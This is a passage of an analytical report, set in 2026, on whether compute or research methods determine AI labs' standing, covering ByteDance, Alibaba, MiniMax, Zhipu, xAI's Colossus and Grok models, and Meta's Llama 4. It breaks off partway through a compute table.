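ByteDance's Seed lab has about ten times DeepSeek's compute, as large a gap as the one between the leading American and Chinese developers. If compute decided the order of labs within China, ByteDance would be far ahead of DeepSeek and Moonshot. By the scaling law, Seed's models should be more than eight months ahead of DeepSeek's.

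ByteDance shows no sign of an eight-month lead over DeepSeek. In July, Interconnects ranked the eight labs with the best models. Moonshot was third, Zhipu fifth and Alibaba eighth, and neither ByteDance nor DeepSeek made the list. The ranking therefore doesn't show which of the two was ahead, but a lab with a lead that large should have made the top eight. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently in training its large language model, Doubao Pro.

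ByteDance may have good reasons for this. It probably needs many of its chips to serve the users of its popular Doubao chatbot, and Seed also makes video and image generators, which a ranking of language models doesn't cover. Outsiders can't download and examine its best models the way they can with DeepSeek's. Even so, ByteDance is a useful counterexample to the claim that compute is sufficient, because it faces the same export controls as its Chinese rivals and hires from the same pool of researchers.

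Alibaba's position is similar. It is one of China's largest cloud companies, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used starting points for other developers, including DeepSeek in its distillation experiment. Yet Qwen 3.7 Max ranked five places below the model from a startup of 300 people. Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed and released smaller ones. Days after K3 came out, Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, relying on size as Moonshot had.

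### Export controls and the direction of the gap

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese labs can still buy Huawei's chips and, when both governments allow it, the slower chips that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Moonshot ran some of K3's benchmark tests on one of these, the H20. Labs can also rent chips in other countries. Patel says this is easy and makes part of the restrictions pointless. Nanos and colleagues reported that smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China. The estimated tenfold gap remains even with all these sources.

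Changing the controls would affect model quality less than one might expect from the number of chips. The scaling law predicts that if stricter enforcement doubled the compute gap to twentyfold, the Chinese lag would grow from eight and a half months to eleven. If looser rules halved the gap, the lag would shrink to six.

Compute more directly limits how many people a lab can serve. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after releasing K3 because it was short of compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing weights helps a company in this position, since others can run the model on their own chips and spread its influence. Low demand can help a lab catch up because it leaves more compute for research and training. If a Chinese lab has a tenth of OpenAI's compute but uses 80% of it for development,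 while OpenAI uses half, the gap in development compute is only about sixfold. A lab loses this advantage when its model becomes popular, as K3 did.

Before K3 was released, leading Chinese researchers were pessimistic about overtaking the US. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Qwen, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that the gap may be "actually widening".

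After K3's release, Interconnects argued that people should raise their estimate of the chance that China will take the lead. It argued that Chinese labs get more out of each dollar, can devote more of their compute to training, and save money by catching up instead of exploring. The first two advantages could help a lab pass the leaders, but the third disappears as the lab catches up and has no one left to follow.

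Epoch AI thinks the gap in chips is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while Chinese chipmakers struggle to expand. It is much less sure about the longer run. It also points out that the leading labs can use their best models to speed up their own research before releasing them, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stays the same.

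## Research compute at MiniMax and Zhipu

Better methods can partly make up for a lack of chips, but researchers find most of those methods by running experiments, which also need chips. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and these disclosures are some of the best evidence of what this research costs a small lab.

### Final runs and everything else

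Denain and Wu compared these disclosures with the cost of the final training runs behind each company's released models. They had to estimate that cost, which they did from each model's training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ FLOP per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

They assumed that H800 chips ran at roughly 15% to 35% of their top speed in the main part of training, and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.2 million. Across the full ranges, the cost varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so the results are rough. Since a lab pays for a model before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models released about three months later.

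| Company | Period of spending | Research and training compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

MiniMax's share is the least certain because almost half of it comes from Hailuo, the company's family of video generators. The estimate for one of them, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the total still includes research on video. Zhipu's share may be too high because the company disclosed only what it paid others for compute, not the cost of its own hardware.

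*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of a similar split for the open Olmo 3 models, so the pattern may extend beyond these three companies. Anthropic's share filing gives a broader breakdown of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). In those six months, Anthropic therefore spent more than 20 times as much on research and training compute as Zhipu did in the year to June 2025.

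### What a copier saves

A rival that knew exactly how OpenAI had built its 2024 models, and could repeat every final training run without a single experiment, would pay about $480 million instead of $5 billion. The $480 million is still more than twice Zhipu's whole budget for research and training compute. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, waiting a year would cut the bill to about $80 million, but the models would then be a year old.

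Denain and Wu expected copying to let companies behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction if its video models count, but Zhipu doesn't. This is weak evidence either way because it covers three companies and the error ranges are wide.

Comparing shares of spending may also understate the savings from copying. Zhipu spent about the same proportion of its budget on other research compute as OpenAI did, but only a twenty-fourth as much in dollars, so it may have skipped many experiments that OpenAI had to run. Even a lab that invents nothing needs some research compute, for example to generate synthetic data. The filings are good evidence that a small lab can't put nearly all its chips into final runs, but they don't show how much compute it takes to find a new method.

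### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure this directly. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the initial training on text) used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were built on. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

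Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. They would cost about $90 today on H800s running at 25% of their top speed, at $2 an hour per chip. The experiments on FlashAttention, a faster way to run a Transformer's attention step, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,400 on the same assumptions.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

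Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a strict compute limit. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half the innovations. Separately, limiting each researcher to eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half. He concluded that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much, and that US export controls probably wouldn't slow it in China.

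The results understate how much compute innovation takes, though. Papers rarely report the failed experiments that came before a success, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. Barnett also couldn't include the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or methods used after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. He gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. One bias instead overstates the compute needed, since researchers with less of it would probably have found ways to run smaller experiments.

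The compute needed to develop an innovation is also rising. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or around $2.2 million. Zhipu's $189 million would pay for about 80 sets of experiments on that scale. That budget leaves room for original research, but a lab with ten failures for every success would get only seven or eight new methods from it.

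### Methods that work better at scale

A small experiment may show that a method works without showing how much it will help a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the older design, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as in Epoch AI's account.

The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. For each, the error falls with training compute C roughly as

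error above the minimum = a × C^(−α)

The error falls faster when α is larger. If two designs have the same α, the better one cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the new design has a larger α, that factor grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new), where C is the compute the old design would need. With exponents of 0.07 and 0.09, for example, each tenfold increase in C makes the factor about 1.7 times larger.

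Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient at that scale. With the other innovations they reviewed, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 3,360 times at that scale, but perhaps only 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap.

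They conclude that large developers have gained the most, which is probably true of a frontier lab compared with a university group. The effect adds less to the gap between OpenAI and Zhipu than that conclusion suggests, because both already use Transformers. The scaling law used throughout this comparison came from Llama models, which are also Transformers, so the estimated lag of eight and a half months for a tenfold gap in chips already includes the benefit of that design. A new design with a larger α would make the same gap matter more.

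Small experiments can also lead researchers to the wrong method. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. It gave too little to the text, partly because their test models were small. At the scale they tested, the rule did about as well as the correction DeepMind published in 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2023 scale it needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance. A lab with only enough compute for the small tests would have had trouble noticing the error.

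Most improvements are easier to judge. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of the changes made to the Transformer since 2017 and found that the remaining model improved with scale at almost the same rate. A small lab's test of such changes should be a good guide to what a big lab would find. However, each change cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from switching to Transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. A lab therefore has to test its improvements in combination, which takes more runs.

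### Choosing experiments well

Good judgement can reduce the number of experiments a lab needs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this by giving people and AI models the same eight research problems, which included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants described each experiment, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill did not affect the result. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing time on one H100.

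Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared models with the best human attempt on each. A model's score is the compute the best human needed to reach a given result, divided by the compute the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the human 40. The model was probably better than the best human attempts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay.

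A saving of this size would matter to a small lab. If all of Zhipu's $189 million had gone to experiments, making them 2.3 times as efficient would have been worth another $246 million of compute. The total of $435 million would still be less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on everything but final training runs in 2024, and OpenAI could use AI models to choose its experiments too.

The tests were also easier than frontier research. They used a single H100, which is far smaller than the clusters labs use, and each problem came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems that drop could be chance. A score of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which isn't quite the same as needing half as many chips, because a lab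 with more chips can run many experiments at once.

None of the 540 final solutions that TasteVal classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' solutions did either, so this isn't clear evidence of a human advantage. People still choose which problems to work on, though, and TasteVal doesn't test that. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six language models write research proposals from papers available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but were far behind in the specific approaches they proposed. This comparison may understate their ability, because a good idea that nobody published gets no credit.

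Judgement may soon depend on how good a lab's own models are. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. A lab whose models were three to five months behind, the lag Interconnects estimated after Kimi K3, would have AI researchers a third to a half as efficient. If it also had a tenth as much compute for experiments, its effective disadvantage would be 20- to 30-fold. It could reduce this by using a rival's model, as some Chinese labs allegedly did with Claude. The models' final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only about every 15 months.

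### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

Nobody has a reliable measure of how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute. If they are good substitutes, a lab with few chips can make up for the shortage by hiring. If each is nearly useless without the other, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to measure this from changes in the relative cost of staff and compute.

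Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that lies between these cases:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

According to this formula, a lab with equally good researchers but a tenth of its rival's research compute would improve its methods at 35% of the rival's speed. It would need 6.6 times as much research labour to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, but they show why a talented team can make up only part of a compute deficit.

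METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues in response that the true share is below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers faster. In the formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute speeds it up by a factor of two, so an analysis that ignored the extra compute would overstate the contribution of AI labour.

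OpenAI's experience that summer also suggests that researchers have more ideas than chips to test them. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips assigned to one kind of research on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved about 85% of that capacity to other models, so they evidently had other experiments ready to run, although some may have been less valuable. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since early 2025, but the company had much more compute by then, so AI assistance can't explain the whole increase.

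Research labour now also includes work done by AI agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher in a year, although OpenAI's own cost is below the list price.

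Anthropic's figures suggest a similar shift. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In one week of July, AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

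These AI researchers do better work when they have more compute for reasoning. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.0 became more efficient as Jaffe and Sherburn let it reason for longer. A version that had to keep thinking while experiments ran cost 53% more and was 1.38 times as efficient as the standard version at its highest effort setting, though the difference in efficiency could be due to chance. A lab with plenty of chips can therefore run more AI researchers and get better judgement from each of them.

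If AI running on a lab's own chips did all of its research, a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips would have a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the experimental compute. Greenblatt's exponents add up to one, so the smaller lab's methods would improve at 10% of its rival's speed instead of 35%. Labs haven't reached that point. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

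## xAI

SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares, SpaceX told investors that "the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centres and power, will determine the future of AI. xAI's history is a good test of this claim. The lab built data centres faster than its rivals and reached the frontier in July 2025 and again in August 2026, but both times it fell behind within weeks. Between those dates its models were mediocre, and it leased much of its hardware to competitors.

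xAI never had the most compute in total. Its 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were less than half of OpenAI's, so trailing OpenAI doesn't count against the claim that compute is sufficient. Trailing Chinese startups with far fewer chips does.

### Colossus, Grok 3 and Grok 4

Musk founded xAI in July 2023 with 12 researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, according to the journalist Amanda Liang in *Musk's xAI exit shows Anthropic's AI strength*. The company released its first model, Grok-1, that November. In 2024 it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and had the first group of chips running after 122 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison is a little unfair because xAI reused the shell of an old factory, but the speed was still exceptional. xAI also ran Colossus mainly on mobile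 gas turbines, which let it start before it had a full grid connection.

A second site followed in 2025. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that xAI bought a Memphis warehouse on 7 March and by 22 August had installed enough cooling for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to get that far. xAI also bought a former power plant just across the border in Mississippi to avoid opposition in Memphis to more turbines. Mississippi regulators let it run turbines there for up to a year without a permit.

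SpaceX's filing shows how fast the capacity grew and what it cost:

| Period | Power for AI computing at the end | Capital spending on AI | Operating loss on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $0.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 2024 | 0.3 gigawatts | $5.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2025 | 0.8 gigawatts | $12.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 1.0 gigawatts | $7.7 billion | $2.5 billion |

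The figures include the social network X, so not all of the losses come from developing AI.

xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on about 100,000 H100s. If they ran for three months at 40% of their top speed, they supplied about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Grok 3 went straight to first place on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

For Grok 4, released that July, xAI kept the initial training the same size as Grok 3's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning now took as much compute as the initial training. Together, these figures imply that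 total training compute rose by a factor of about 1.8, from 1.1 to 2 times the compute used for the initial training.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, nearly 90 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. It also estimates that the training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much computation in those hours, the chips would have had to run at more than half of their top speed. At a quarter of their top speed, they would have supplied 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rely on vague public statements from xAI.

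Grok 4 took first place on the Intelligence Index, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI also reported that Grok 4 scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the next-best model scored 26.9%. xAI had not existed two years earlier, and it now had arguably the best model in the world. Musk's money and fast construction made this possible, but xAI also started with experienced researchers and could use methods other labs had already worked out.

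Grok 4's lead lasted about four weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was slightly better on composite benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took three to eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, depending on how fast Grok 4's chips ran. By the scaling law, an advantage of this size should put a model four to seven months ahead. Since Grok 4 wasn't ahead of GPT-5 at all, xAI's methods were probably about four to seven months behind OpenAI's. The comparison also supports Epoch AI's view that Grok 4, like Grok 3, was inefficient for its size.

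Mertens and colleagues ranked xAI's earlier large models as the most efficient, but the margin of error was so wide that the ranking is weak evidence.

### The slump

xAI's computing power more than doubled during 2025, but its position got worse. By 2026 all 12 of the researchers who had founded the lab with Musk had left, Liang reports, and Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right the first time around".

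Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, shows how far xAI had fallen behind. Artificial Analysis' comparison with a later Grok model implies that Grok 4.3 scored 38 on a version of the Intelligence Index where the best model scored 63. Kimi K2.6, released the same month by Moonshot, a startup with far less compute than xAI, scored 44 on the version in use in July. The two versions may differ slightly, but that probably doesn't explain a six-point gap.

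xAI's case is stronger evidence that compute is not enough to keep a lab at the frontier than ByteDance's weak results are, because Grok had relatively few users and xAI had spare chips.

### Leasing Colossus 1

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 220,000 Nvidia chips, because it couldn't keep up with demand for Claude. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. According to SpaceX's filing, the full agreement covers about 325,000 chips at both Memphis sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The total would come to nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), but after the first three months either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Google then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips for $920 million a month, according to Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT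 than a frontier lab* (2026).

Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If the other 105,000 chips in Anthropic's lease are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the whole lease comes to about 560,000 H100-equivalents. That is at least 80% of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI had added more chips since then and, according to the filing, kept enough compute for its own models. But it could now use much less compute than it owned.

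Observers have offered several reasons for the lease, and the evidence for them varies in quality:

| Explanation | Main evidence | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | The company says it can serve both its own models and its tenants | SpaceX's filing |
| Weak demand for Grok | Grok earned less than $1 billion a year | A named analyst's estimate |
| The coming share sale | The rent exceeds the AI business's operating loss | SpaceX's filing for the amounts, analysts for the motive |
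| Mixed hardware | Colossus 1 contains three kinds of Nvidia chips | A bank's report and outside estimates |
| Low utilisation | The chips achieved 11% of their potential | Press reports without a named source |

The technical explanations come mainly from a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, described in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Colossus 1 combined roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s because xAI installed whatever chips it could get. When chips train a model together, all of them have to finish each step before any can begin the next, so the faster chips wait for the slower ones. Serving users doesn't require this coordination, which would make the site more useful to Anthropic than to xAI.

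The mix of chips can explain only a small part of the problem. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so only the 20,000 GB200s would be slowed down. If each GB200 can do the work of 2.5 H100s, the site's full capacity is 250,000 H100-equivalents. Slowing every chip to the speed of an H100 leaves 220,000, a loss of 12%. xAI could also have given the faster chips more work or used them for something else. Tom's Hardware's headline claim that Colossus 1 couldn't train Grok is wrong, because xAI trained Grok 4 there.

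Combining Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in a single training run would add another delay, because chips at one site would have to wait for results from the other. xAI could avoid this delay by using the sites for separate jobs, such as a training run at one and experiments at the other, so it is a weak reason to give up either site.

Poor utilisation could matter much more, if reports that xAI used only 11% of its chips' theoretical speed are right. Even a good training run uses well under half of that speed, so Tom's Hardware overstates the waste when it says that 89% of the computing power was lost. DeepSeek's V3 run reached about 23%, and Meta and Google typically reach 40% or more. At 11%, 220,000 chips do as much work as 105,000 at DeepSeek's rate or 60,000 at 40%, which would explain how a lab with so many chips could fall behind. But the figure is unconfirmed, and The Innovation Attorney,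 a newsletter that analysed the filing, notes that SpaceX disclosed no utilisation rate.

xAI later spent six to eight months of 2026 rewriting its software for training and running models, with help from engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. This makes a software problem more believable, because a company competing with other labs would be unlikely to do this if its existing software used the chips well.

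The case for weak demand is better documented. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research put Grok's annual revenue at under $1 billion and Anthropic's at more than $40 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*). The filing reports $818 million in quarterly revenue for the whole AI business, including advertising on X, but gives no separate figure for Grok. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* also describes the lease as a way to earn money from idle capacity.

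The share sale probably influenced the timing. SpaceX filed confidentially for the sale on 1 April and listed in June, and analysts told Roytburg that a well-known customer would help SpaceX present itself as a cloud company. The money also mattered, because the AI business lost an average of $823 million a month in the first quarter. The Anthropic lease alone brings in more than that, but it covers only about half of what the business was spending on new equipment. Alderson adds that Google owns part of SpaceX and gains from a higher valuation, and that Musk was fighting OpenAI in court and may have wanted to help its rival.

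But both tenants did need chips. Anthropic's rent works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, well above the usual H100 price of roughly $2, though many of the chips are newer and faster than H100s.

None of this explains why xAI didn't use its spare chips for research. A lab that believed more experiments would give it the best model would have had good reason to keep the chips. xAI may have needed the cash, or it may have lacked the researchers and software to get much out of them. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, each extra chip adds less when there are fewer researchers to use it. Either way, the lease suggests that in May 2026 chips weren't what most limited xAI's models.

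### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Cursor

xAI was back at the frontier three months after the lease, which many observers had seen as a surrender. Liang wrote that Musk had abandoned the competition to build frontier models, and Alderson called the lease a serious retreat.

xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July at a much lower price than its rivals' models (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*). It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, just after changing its name to SpaceXAI. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's. That was 5 points above Grok 4.5's score and 23 above Grok 4.3's.

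Grok 4.6 was also more efficient than Claude Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, the private test of long office projects. It finished tasks in about 53 steps, compared with 103 for Opus 5, and read a quarter as much text, but Opus 5 did better work.

Of the 23 points, 18 came between Grok 4.3 in April and Grok 4.5 in July. At least three things changed in that period or shortly before it:

- **Colossus 2.** According to the Mirae Asset report, xAI had moved its main training work to the new site, where all the chips were of the Blackwell generation.
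- **Staff.** The AI business spent $262 million more on research employees in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and some SpaceX engineers moved over to work on AI software.
- **Cursor.** On 19 April SpaceX made an agreement with Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, to exchange computing capacity for staff, data and technical knowledge.

A sudden increase in compute can't easily explain the recovery. xAI already had 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, months before it released the weak Grok 4.3, and by July it had leased out a large share of its chips. But new chips take time to affect models, so Colossus 2 could still have contributed a good deal. Grok 4.5 used a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, while Grok 4.3 may have depended on older work.

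Even so, the new base model wasn't unusually large. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, though both labs had far fewer chips than xAI. xAI hasn't published how many parameters Grok 4.5 uses on each token or how much text it trained on, so it could have taken much more compute to train than either of those models.

The timing fits Cursor's contribution better, because the 80 days between the agreement and the release of Grok 4.5 were too few to plan and train a large model from scratch but enough to improve one with new data. Cursor could supply prompts, code and records of how developers work with AI. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* notes that Grok had lagged its rivals especially in writing code, so this was the data xAI most needed. Musk said that newer versions of Grok had improved after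 training on "a lot" of Cursor's data, but he was also justifying an expensive purchase, so his claim doesn't settle the matter.

The test results are consistent with a large contribution from Cursor. Grok 4.6 did best at agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and scored 88% on the coding test Terminal-Bench, about level with the leaders. It also came second in a test of professional office work and was among the top two in a customer-service test. Coding data may help with these tasks indirectly, but xAI must also have improved its training more broadly.

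The lab trained Grok 4.6 for longer, added AI-generated data meant to improve reasoning, and used Grok 4.5 to help prepare the next stage of training, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The 5-point gain in a month came largely from work on data and training methods.

The price of Cursor suggests that SpaceX thought it lacked a lot besides chips. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the original agreement as part of an effort to catch up in coding, and in June SpaceX decided to go ahead with the purchase. The $60 billion, payable in shares, is more than twice the $26.5 billion that the AI business had spent on buildings and equipment from 2023 to March 2026. SpaceX was also buying a growing company with billions in cash, so the price doesn't reflect the value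 of Cursor's data and staff alone.

These changes came too close together to separate their effects. Most likely, Colossus 2 gave xAI a good enough base model, and Cursor's data and people helped turn it into a competitive product. Kimi K3 shows that a lab could reach nearly the same score with much less hardware. In August, the model was just behind Grok 4.6 and cost the same per task.

### Grok 4.8 and the wait for Grok 5

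xAI's second stay at the frontier was as short as its first. By 9 September, four weeks after the release of Grok 4.6, OpenAI had moved ahead with GPT-6 Astra. On 14 September Musk said that xAI's next model, Grok 4.7, was about as good as Claude Opus 5.0 but not its successor, Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thought that xAI might have to wait until Grok 4.9 to match Astra or Anthropic's Fable.

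Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters and is the first model that Musk has said xAI trained with the rewritten software. In September he expected its training to finish within days. He did not say until 10 November that it had moved on to reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He gave the software rewrite as one reason for the delay. The rewrite may let xAI get more out of each chip in the future, but in 2026 it slowed the lab down while competitors were releasing new models every few weeks.

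The same day, someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said it couldn't and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in testing in early December.

Under the scaling law, larger models alone may not keep xAI at the frontier. Grok 4.8 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Grok 4.5. With the same amount of training text and the same fraction of parameters in use, it would need 1.7 times as much compute, equivalent to just under two months of frontier progress. If xAI increased the text in proportion, compute would rise 2.8-fold, equivalent to a little under four months. Five months have passed since Grok 4.5 came out, so xAI also needs better methods to stay the same distance from the leaders.

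Grok 5 is meant to be a much bigger step. In November 2025 Musk said it would have 6 trillion parameters, and in April 2026 he said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. He hasn't said which will become Grok 5. By the same calculation, a model with 6 trillion parameters would take 4 to 16 times as much compute as Grok 4.5, equivalent to five to ten months of progress. That could be enough to put xAI at the frontier again if its methods are as good as other labs'.

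新智元 points out that one model can't prove or disprove the value of scale, particularly when its training compute is unknown. Grok 5 will also differ from earlier models in its software and data, and Musk plans to include 25 years of SpaceX's engineering records in the data. In November he thought Grok 5 could surpass Opus 5.5 in another two or three months. xAI originally planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, so it would be about a year late even if Musk's estimate held.

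## Meta

When Meta fell behind, it had a much longer record in AI than xAI. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report by Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the best open-weight model at its release in 2024. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, trailed the models of DeepSeek, which had far fewer chips. Meta then spent billions on researchers and training data as well as more chips. In early September 2026 it ranked second among AI labs, behind Anthropic, but two months later it was well behind Google.

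### Llama 4's training compute

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and described a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, like DeepSeek's V3. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives their parameter counts, and the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives training token counts for the two smaller models. For Behemoth, the table uses 30 trillion tokens, Meta's stated minimum for its overall training data.

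| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
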